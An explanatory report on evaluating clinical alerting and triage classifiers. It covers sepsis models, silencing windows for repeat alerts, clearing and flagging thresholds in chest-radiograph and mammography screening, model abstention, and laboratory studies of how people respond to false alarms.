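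### Why precision drops from 14.5% to 4%

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the second Epic model both by patient and by prediction, on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model was untuned and ran without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, precision counted by patient was 14.5%, or about six false alarms per true alert. Counted by prediction, it was about 4%, or 24 false alarms per true alert.

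The patient-level method uses one score per hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. The prediction-level method, starting two hours after admission, compares the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeats this every hour.

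Much of the gap comes from scoring the same patient repeatedly. A patient who never develops sepsis but scores above the threshold at ten hourly checks adds one false alarm to the patient-level count and ten to the prediction-level count. Patients who do develop sepsis also add false alarms to the prediction-level count. For example, a high score 20 hours before sepsis counts as a false alarm at the prediction level but not at the patient level.

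Repeated scoring also lowers the base rate. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, but 72% of cases began within the first 12 hours, so later checks had few cases left to find. In Boulanger's data, 23.4% of intensive care stays included a deterioration, but only 4.4% of the five-minute periods fell in the 12 hours before one. A hospital that used the 23.4% to calculate the precision of a score updated every five minutes would greatly overestimate the share of alerts that are correct.

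The AUROC also dropped, from 0.86 when calculated per patient to 0.62 when calculated per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level figure is too high, partly because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, leaving less time for a false alarm. The patient-level method also selects scores using the time sepsis began, which clinicians don't know in advance.

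Patient-level precision is still useful to a hospital that wants to put each flagged patient on a watchlist once. For a nurse who receives repeated alerts, the share that are correct is closer to prediction-level precision, though how close depends on which repeats the software suppresses.

### Four ways to suppress repeat alerts

In this example, a system scores a patient every hour against a threshold of 0.30, and the patient deteriorates at hour 11. The table shows when the system would send alerts (A) under different rules.

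| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| No suppression | A | | A | A | A | | A | A | A | A |
| Five-hour silencing window | A | | | | | | A | | | |
| Three high scores in a row | | | | | A | | | | A | |
| Merging into episodes | A | | | | | | | | | A |

All three rules reduce eight alerts to two, but the alerts come at different times.

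A silencing window blocks further alerts on the same patient for a fixed period. Here the alert at hour 1 blocks others until hour 6. The score is low at hour 6, so the next alert comes at hour 7.

In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) simulated silencing repeat alerts for windows of 0, 12 and 24 hours in a children's intensive care unit of about 100 beds in Philadelphia. They used records covering 60,251 patient-days and a classifier called P-WIN, which predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation. With hourly scoring, a 12-hour window and a threshold low enough to give an alert before 80% of emergencies, P-WIN produced 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten per 12-hour shift for the whole unit. When P-WIN scored patients only every 12 hours, the 12-hour window made no difference because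 there were no repeats to remove.

Another rule sends an alert only after several high scores in a row. If each score had an independent 1% chance of being falsely high, three in a row would happen by chance once in a million. Real scores cluster, so the benefit is much smaller. The rule filters out brief spikes, such as those from a loose sensor, but does little about a well patient whose score stays high all day. It also delays true alerts, by at least half an hour if the rule requires three high scores and scoring happens every 15 minutes. In the table, it moves the first alert from hour 1 to hour 5.

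Merging treats a run of high scores as one episode. In the table, an episode ends after two low scores in a row, and a second alert goes out only if the score rises by 0.20 above its opening value. Boulanger describes a similar rule for MedROAD V3, the cardiac monitoring system mentioned above. MedROAD rescores patients every five minutes, so without merging, two hours above the threshold would produce 24 alerts. Its rule works as follows:

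1. The first high score opens an episode and triggers an alert.
2. Further high scores trigger nothing unless the risk climbs well above its opening value, and a limit on these extra alerts stops a steady rise from producing a stream of them.
3. If a clinician acknowledges the episode, alerts stop until the episode ends or the risk escalates.
4. The episode closes only after the risk has stayed below the threshold for a sustained period, so a score that hovers around the threshold does not keep opening new ones.

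Boulanger replayed this rule on past records with a threshold that flagged 90% of the five-minute periods in the 12 hours before a deterioration. The rule cut alerts from 21.2 to 2.11 per patient-day. The classifier's scores did not change, and Boulanger warns against presenting such a reduction as an improvement in the model.

A system can stop alerting for a time after the event it was meant to predict, when staff already know that the patient is in trouble. Researchers call this censoring. Mehta and colleagues censored alerts for 24 hours after each emergency. Boulanger discarded everything after a patient's first deterioration, because the records then show the resulting treatment, and a model could learn to recognise that instead of predicting the event. A live hospital system that keeps scoring these patients will produce more alerts than such studies suggest.

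Censoring can also change the number of events that count towards sensitivity. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026, *P-WIN deployment*) ran P-WIN on live data for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. They recorded 363 emergencies, but only 99 remained after they excluded any that occurred in the first hour of an admission or within 24 hours of an earlier emergency.

### Whether silencing improves precision

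Silencing repeats reliably reduces the number of alerts, but it may not raise the share that are correct, because it removes true repeats along with false ones. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silencing window at their four health systems. The window substantially reduced the number of alerts, which were most frequent just after admission, but the share that were correct stayed low. The researchers concluded that silencing cannot improve the accuracy of alerts.

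That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the effect of silencing repeat alerts depends on whether patients with or without the condition produce more of them. In the study's data from Emory, 14% of high scores were correct over the whole stay, but 25% of flagged patients had sepsis, so sending one alert per stay would have raised precision. At MetroHealth it would have lowered precision from 24% to 20%, and at Michigan and Oregon it would have made no difference.

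In the live test of P-WIN, precision was low even with a long silencing window. The system scored patients every 30 minutes and silenced repeat alerts for 12 hours. It gave an alert between 1 and 24 hours before 73% of the 99 emergencies and produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, almost exactly the load in the earlier simulation. But only 4% of the alerts were correct. Some patients triggered an alert roughly every 12 hours, as often as the window allowed, in the three days before their first emergency.

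Tweedy and colleagues compared P-WIN with the unit's older rule-based warning tool and with the lists of high-risk patients that staff drew up at twice-daily meetings.

| | Emergencies detected | Precision per admission | Precision per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-WIN | 73% | 12% | 4% |
| Older warning tool | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff meetings | 23% | 11% | 10% |

The three methods had almost the same precision per admission, but per alert the staff meetings were more than twice as precise as P-WIN. They detected less than a third as many emergencies as P-WIN did.

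### Comparing alarm counts between systems

Counting by admission can also understate differences in workload. In the earlier simulation, Mehta and colleagues set P-WIN to detect 38% of emergencies, the same share as the older tool. The older tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each one with an emergency, about 1.6 times P-WIN's 6.0. But it produced more than three times as many alerts per patient-day (0.10 against 0.03) because it alerted repeatedly on the same patients.

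Differences in sensitivity can mislead as well. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alarm on past data from 526 patients who received hospital care at home. The first kind used simple limits on heart rate and breathing rate, plus an alarm for falls. The second used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The third used a machine-learning algorithm that looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. An alarm counted as correct if it was linked to a change in the patient's care. Multiplying each alarm rate by its precision gives the number of correct alarms:

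| Type of alarm | Alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | Precision | Correct alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limits | 132 | 7.3% | 9.6 |
| NEWS | 5 | 24.7% | 1.2 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 18.1% | 5.8 |

NEWS produced 96% fewer alarms than the simple limits, but also about 87% fewer correct ones. Machine learning produced 76% fewer alarms and 40% fewer correct ones, which looks like a better tradeoff. But some of the correct alarms from the simple limits may have been repeats about the same problem, so the reductions in correct alarms may overstate how many problems the other two methods missed. All three methods were weak at identifying patients who had a safety event, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.66. Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company, funded the study.

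A low alert count can mean that a system is barely working. MedROAD's software came with a threshold of 0.72 that nobody had fitted to any group of patients. When Boulanger tested it, only 621 of 160,748 scores reached the threshold, and the system gave an alert in just 13% of the stays that included a deterioration. The scores were well calibrated, so a threshold of 0.72 required a 72% chance of deterioration within 12 hours, which hardly any patient had at any given moment. To flag 90% of the periods before a deterioration, the threshold had to be 0.023. Boulanger points out that hospitals are unlikely to notice this kind of failure, because the ranking and calibration of the scores look fine and the only sign is a lack of alerts.

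### Deterioration during a silencing window

Suppose a nurse responds to an alert at 2 p.m. and finds nothing wrong. With an eight-hour silencing window, the system will not send another alert if the patient starts to deteriorate at 6 p.m.

Tuttle and colleagues tested an eight-hour window on the second Epic model and found that the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which patients who later developed sepsis often had and which blocked alerts closer to onset. The drop may overstate the harm, because an early alert can make staff more watchful even if it counts as a false alarm. That benefit is lost if staff dismiss the alert and rely on getting another.

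A shorter window reduces this risk but lets more repeats through. Another option is to let the most serious alerts bypass the window. *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards* describes a contactless monitoring system with three levels of severity. After an alert at either of the lower two levels, the system is silent for three hours. At the highest level it repeats the alert every ten minutes, so a single patient can set off six alerts an hour. The threshold for that level therefore has to be strict.

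MedROAD's rule of alerting again when the risk climbs also helps, but only if the score rises far and early enough. In the ten-hour example, the second alert under the episode rule comes at hour 10, just one hour before the patient deteriorates.

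## Systems with one threshold to flag and another to clear

The sepsis models described so far use a single threshold. If a patient's score stays below it, no alert goes out, and nurses and doctors care for the patient as they would without the model. In radiology, a person normally reads every image, so a classifier can remove work as well as add it. A system designed to do both uses two thresholds. It flags cases above the upper threshold for urgent or extra review and clears cases below the lower one, which then get less human reading or none. Cases in between get the usual reading.

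Hospitals have good reason to set the clearing threshold very low. If the system wrongly flags a case, a reviewer looks at it and dismisses it. If the system wrongly clears one, perhaps nobody will ever look at it, and the hospital may learn of the error only when the patient returns with symptoms. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which considers such a system for the United Kingdom, adds that there are no established rules on who would be accountable.

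### Ten thousand cases in three piles

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 cases are real and d′ is 2. The hospital flags at 60% sensitivity, which sends 515 cases to urgent review. It sets the lower threshold at 99% sensitivity, so 99% of real cases score above it. The formula for d′ gives a false positive rate of 63% at that threshold, so 37% of the cases without the condition fall below it. The system clears about 3,650 cases, including 2 real ones.

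The first row of the table shows this arrangement, and each other row changes one threshold. The number of real cases in each pile is in brackets.

| Clear at | Flag at | Cleared | Flagged | Left for ordinary reading | Base rate among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity | 3,650 (2) | 515 (120) | 5,835 (78) | 1.3% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 1,351 (0) | 515 (120) | 8,134 (80) | 1.0% |
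| 95% | 60% | 6,269 (10) | 515 (120) | 3,216 (70) | 2.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 3,650 (2) | 1,369 (160) | 4,981 (38) | 0.8% |

Only the clearing threshold changes how many cases people read. At five minutes a case, clearing at 99% sensitivity saves about 304 hours. Lowering the sensitivity to 95% clears another 2,619 cases and saves 218 more hours, but 8 of those cases, about 1 in 330, are real. The flagging threshold only moves cases between the urgent pile and the ordinary one, as the last row shows.

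If the scores were calibrated, the clearing threshold in the first row would be about 0.0014, so a case just below it would have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of being real.

Errors this rare are hard to monitor. Suppose the hospital checks a random 5% of the cleared pile, or about 180 cases. The sample has only a 10% chance of including either of the 2 real cases, so finding neither is weak evidence that clearing is safe.

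### Clearing normal chest radiographs

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial classifier on 63,083 adult chest radiographs from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The trial was silent, so the classifier's results did not affect how radiologists reported the images.

The classifier rated 12,422 radiographs (20%) as normal. It recognised 97% of the abnormal radiographs but only 35% of the normal ones. Experts then reviewed cases where the classifier disagreed with the radiologist's report. They set aside 412 because software had mislabelled the report, and judged that the classifier had missed a clinically significant finding in 31.

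Storey and colleagues report that significant misses made up 0.05% of all radiographs. A hospital deciding whether to leave cleared images unread needs the rate among cleared images, which is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. The true rate could be higher, because a finding that both the classifier and the radiologist missed would not have shown up as a disagreement.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a Dutch study, compared two thresholds for clearing images on 1,670 radiographs from two medical centres, of which 479 were normal. The researchers' conservative threshold cleared 314 images, of which 60 were abnormal. The vendor's recommended threshold cleared 753, of which 311 were abnormal. More than half of the 439 additional images were abnormal. A hospital that used the vendor's threshold would have left all 311 abnormal images unread, though some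 of the abnormalities may not have mattered for treatment. Clearing is also harder when abnormalities are this common. They appeared in 71% of these radiographs, compared with a base rate of 2% in the worked example.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes another study, which tried three thresholds. The threshold that missed 0.1% of the radiographs with a notable finding cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. Allowing a 1% miss rate raised the cleared share to 47.1%, but allowing 2% raised it only to 52.7%.

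The radiologists' reports in that study missed about 13% of the radiographs with a notable finding. Plesner, one of the researchers, said in a press release from RSNA, a radiology society, that software could report more than 20% of all chest radiographs with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. But counting errors without weighing their severity can make the classifier look safer than it is. AuntMinnie reports that the classifier's mistakes were on average potentially more severe than the radiologists', probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation.

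### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms and recall her for further tests if they suspect cancer. Two large studies have used AI scores to change this process, but neither let the software clear a woman without a human reading her mammograms.

The German study, called PRAIM, ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software with two functions:

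- Normal triage tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The developers set this threshold on earlier data so that it would tag about 60% of examinations.
- A safety net covers the most suspicious 1.5%. It stays silent unless the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious, and then shows an alert, marks the region and asks the radiologist to reconsider.

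Showing the mark only after the first judgment reduces the risk that radiologists accept false marks. It also avoids alerts about suspicious examinations that the radiologist has already caught. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations reached the safety net's threshold, but radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of the cancers found in the group. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

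The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Its software gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring below 10, and two read those scoring 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software marked suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or more. For roughly the top 1% of examinations, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

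| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Assignment | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random |
| Low scores | 57% tagged normal, still read twice | 92% read once |
| High scores | 1.5% covered by the safety net | 7% read twice |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, AI and standard | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, AI and standard | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
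| Share of recalls that found cancer, AI and standard | 17.9% and 14.9% | 30.5% and 25.5% |
| Change in number of readings | None | 44% fewer |

The German rates in the table are statistically adjusted. Radiologists could see the normal tags before choosing which software to read with, and some read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group than in the comparison group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000 women). After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the team of radiologists and the AI's prediction, it was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The cancer detection rate was higher with AI both before and after adjustment. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but the study provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Researchers from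 Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem. In the AI group, radiologists detected 76 more cancers and made only 7 more false-positive recalls, with 48,444 fewer readings. They could overrule the software and often did, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the highest-scoring group. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that a low false-positive rate depends on radiologists keeping the final decision.

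### What happens when nobody reads the cleared examinations

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if radiologists had not read any of the normal-tagged examinations. The programme would have needed 57% fewer readings. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Recalls would have fallen so much because reading the normal-tagged examinations produced many false alarms. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women after reading those examinations and found 20 cancers, or about 1 per 95 recalls.

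Screening found 2,881 cancers in the whole study, and 45 of them were in examinations tagged as normal, so the clearing threshold had an apparent sensitivity of 98.4%. This figure leaves out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman has had a normal result.

A classifier can look much less sensitive when interval cancers are counted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of the MASAI software to Norwegian data. The version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so a score below 10 was not necessarily an error. Still,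 a hospital that set its clearing threshold using only screen-detected cancers would be too confident about the cases it cleared.

MASAI's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), do include interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI-supported screening be no more than 20% worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

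This is good evidence that a programme can replace two readings with one for low-scoring examinations when radiologists also have AI support. It doesn't show that the programme could drop the remaining reading, or how much of the result is due to the thresholds and how much to the marks on the images.

The size of each pile can also differ from what the developers intended. MASAI's software was supposed to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but gave it to 7.2%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that running Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites revealed a shift in the data large enough to require a new threshold. Reviewers soon notice a shift that enlarges the flagged pile, but a similar shift that makes the system clear more cases it should have flagged may not prompt any complaints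 that would reveal it.

### Readers miss more when targets are rare

Sorting also changes the base rate in each pile, which can affect how well people read the cases in it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Other laboratories have replicated the finding many times.

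Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

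One explanation is that people raise their own threshold for reporting something they rarely see. The radiologists flagged fewer cancer-free mammograms in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%), as expected if their threshold was higher there, although that difference could be due to chance. The rates also imply a lower d′ in the clinic (about 1.4 against 1.8), so a stricter threshold may not be the whole explanation. Another difference was that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient.

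In the 10,000-case example, the flagged pile has a base rate of 23%, so its readers should be less prone to this effect. Clearing alone would raise the base rate among the remaining cases from 2% to 3.1%, because it removes mostly cases without the condition. Flagging then removes many of the real cases and lowers the rate to 1.3%. The overall drop from 2% to 1.3% is small compared with the laboratory's drop from 50% to 1%, and it may not affect readers much. The effect is a larger concern if people still read the cleared pile, where only about 1 case in 1,800 is real.

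MASAI's designers tried to use the effect by showing radiologists each examination's risk score, to make them more reluctant to recall women in the low-risk group and readier to recall those in the high-risk group. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". The final results fit this idea, since sensitivity rose without an increase in the false positive rate. But the trial had no group in which examinations were sorted the same way and radiologists didn't see the scores, so it can't show whether seeing them helped.

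PRAIM gives a rough indication of what happens to examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading them, compared with 30 seconds for examinations that had no tag or alert.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

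The AI group found fewer cancers per examination, as one would expect if the tags made radiologists less likely to notice them. But its recall rate was slightly higher, whereas one would expect a lower rate if radiologists had simply become more reluctant to recall. The cancer counts are so small that the difference in cancers found is hard to distinguish from chance. The groups were also self-selected, and some radiologists in the comparison group had seen the tags in the worklist. It is unclear from these figures whether the laboratory effect carries over to AI-sorted lists.

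### Systems that decline to judge

A case can land in the middle pile because its score is neither high nor low. A different problem arises when the classifier has seen too few similar cases for its score to mean much. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, checks for this before it gives a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe three steps:

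1. The model condenses the patient's measurements into a short numerical summary, designed to be less sensitive to missing data and to differences between hospitals.
2. It compares the summary with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. If the summary does not resemble either set closely enough, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and stops.
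3. Otherwise, it calculates a risk score and compares it with the alert threshold.

In tests on more than 6 million prediction windows, COMPOSER made no prediction for about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with sepsis. For a median of about 1% of sepsis patients, it made no prediction in any of the windows where it should have predicted sepsis.

The researchers compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network that used the same inputs, with both set to 80% sensitivity. At a hospital that had not supplied any training data, COMPOSER had far fewer false alarms:

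| Hospital unit | False alarms per 100 patient-hours, ordinary network | False alarms per 100 patient-hours, COMPOSER | Reduction | Precision, ordinary network | Precision, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 29.6 | 4.3 | 85% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Emergency department | 17.2 | 3.8 | 78% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, this would cut false alarms from about six an hour to slightly less than one. Yet precision hardly changed. If COMPOSER had kept the same number of true alerts while removing 85% of the false ones, precision in intensive care would have risen from 23% to more than half. The false-alarm and precision figures probably count alerts differently, so the reduction does not mean that a much larger share of COMPOSER's alerts was correct.

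The comparison also can't show how much of the reduction came from abstaining. COMPOSER differed from the ordinary network in its first step as well, and it abstained on only about a quarter of the non-sepsis windows in intensive care. Abstention could account for most of the reduction only if the ordinary network had raised most of its false alarms in those windows. A clearer test would run COMPOSER with and without abstention.

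The hospital study did not include such a test either. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) followed COMPOSER's introduction at two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. At a threshold set for 80% sensitivity, the system sent nurses 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. The departments together see about 100,000 patients a year, so this is roughly 3 alerts per 100 patients. Besides abstaining, the system kept the number down by alerting only when a nurse opened the patient's chart and by pausing alerts for 8 or 12 hours after a response.

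Over five months with COMPOSER in use, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model predicted without it. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group from the same period. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that abstention cuts false alarms by 75%, but they did not measure the reduction themselves. They also did not study how alerts affected patients who did not have sepsis.

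When a system abstains, staff also have to decide what to do with the indeterminate case. A radiology department can send it to the middle pile for ordinary reading, but a ward may have no such pile. If the system shows nothing when it abstains, nurses can't tell that patient from one with a low score and may be wrongly reassured. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the right response isn't obvious. They suggest separating cases with missing data from those with unusual readings, so that the system could, for example, prompt staff to order the missing blood tests.

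## Laboratory evidence on how people respond to false alarms

In human-factors research, compliance means acting as if a condition is present when there is an alert, and reliance means acting as if it is absent when there is no alert, as when a nurse sees no alert for a patient and turns to other work. Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction in the early 2000s, also claimed that a rational person's compliance should depend only on precision, and their reliance only on the share of silences that are correct, which clinical papers call the negative predictive value. He and two colleagues later tested this claim (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, 2012).

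In the 10,000-case example with a base rate of 2%, lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity from 60% to 95% cuts precision from 23% to 5%. The share of unflagged cases that are correctly unflagged rises only from 99.2% to 99.8%. On Meyer's account, reviewers should become much less ready to act on an alert and hardly any more confident when there is none. If false alarms also make people less willing to trust that a case with no alert is safe to ignore, a low threshold does further harm, because reviewers will spend time watching cases that were correctly left unflagged.

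The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people who have experienced false alarms respond to alerts, including true ones, more slowly or less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links the effect to falling trust in the alarm system, but some of the effect may be a sensible response to low precision.

### Responding to only some of the alarms

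In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all or none of the alarms.

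Matching is a poor strategy, though it may feel like a reasonable compromise. Suppose 400 alarms arrive, 100 of them are true, and the person cannot tell which.

| Strategy | Needless responses | True alarms ignored | Total cost if each error costs 1 | Total cost if ignoring a true alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Respond to a random quarter (matching) | 75 | 75 | 150 | 825 |
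| Ignore all | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true always gives a result between those of responding to every alarm and responding to none. All the alarms look alike, so if one is worth responding to, they all are. At a precision of 25%, responding is worthwhile whenever ignoring a true alarm does more than three times as much harm as responding to a false one. In most safety work it does far more harm than that, yet a person who matches will still ignore three-quarters of the true alarms. Responding selectively makes sense only if the person can tell which alarms are more likely to be true.

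Manzey and colleagues found less matching in the first of their four experiments. In it, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while an alarm system judged containers of product. The system always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, so the alarms had a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students could not check whether an alarm was true.

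Students used several different strategies, although their average response rates looked like matching, at least up to a precision of 50%. In the second half of the session, for example, the group with 10% precision responded to about 16% of alarms on average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 3 responded to nearly all, and 16 responded to some and not others. This last group mostly responded more often than matching would predict. At a precision of 50%, they responded to 66% of alarms.

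These students may have matched less because they knew more about their alarms. They had practised on 100 containers with feedback after every decision, and the researchers then told them exactly how many hits, misses and false alarms to expect. The researchers also penalised both kinds of error equally. Under those rules, ignoring every alarm was the best strategy at any precision below 50%, and it left more time for the other task. The cry-wolf effect was partly rational in this experiment, though the same behaviour could be disastrous in a real plant. Manzey and colleagues suggest that where a miss could do great harm and staff cannot check alarms, employers should order staff to respond to every alarm, as pilots must with collision-avoidance warnings.

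The drop in response may also be sudden rather than gradual. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

### Checking alarms instead of ignoring them

A nurse can usually examine the patient before deciding what to do about an alert. In their other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check an alarm against data that always showed whether it was correct. Checking took time away from the students' other work.

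| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true | Most common response when 90% were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No checking | Ignore | Respond |
| 2 | 80 | A check took about 8 seconds | Check | Respond without checking |
| 3 | 60 | A check took about 14 seconds | Check | Respond without checking |
| 4 | 60 | Checking possible, with an extra task to do | Ignore | Respond without checking |

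The option to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, only two of the 32 students whose alarms had a precision of 10% or 30% ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session. The groups with the least precise alarms made the highest share of correct decisions about them, with 98% correct at a precision of 10%, compared with 87% at a precision of 90%. They checked nearly every alarm, while students with more precise alarms often responded without checking and were sometimes wrong.

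All this checking reduced the number of chemical orders students completed. The three groups with a precision of 50% or less completed about 19% fewer than the equivalent groups in the first experiment. Many of the checks were arguably unnecessary. At a precision of 10%, ignoring an alarm carried a 10% risk of error, the same as responding without a check at a precision of 90%. Students accepted that risk when the error would be a false alarm but checked when it would be a miss, even though both errors lost them the same number of points.

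Nearly doubling the time per check made little difference, but adding another task led students with 10% precision to go back to ignoring most of their alarms. At 30% precision, checking remained the most common response despite the extra work. The workload experiment had only 12 students in each group, too few to show exactly where between 10% and 30% people stop checking.

These results complicate the earlier example in which a hospital lowered its threshold and staff responded to fewer true alerts. If staff have time to check, they may keep responding to alerts, and the false alarms will then harm their other work. If they are already busy, the lower threshold may add alerts just when they stop checking them. Checking a hospital alert also takes much longer than eight seconds, and may not show whether the alert is true.

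### False alarms compared with misses

Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so it matters which of the two harms human performance more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared them directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their experiment, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge for failures, and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

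After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no help. For the other three, a synthesized voice announced failures with varying accuracy, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. The researchers later dropped one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
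|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Aid's hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Aid's misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Aid's false alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Aid's correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Precision | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences correct | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Students' average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

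Both faulty aids made 32 errors, but students whose aid gave false alarms were less accurate than students with the miss-prone aid and took more than twice as long to respond. They also did worse than students with no aid, while the miss-prone group did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

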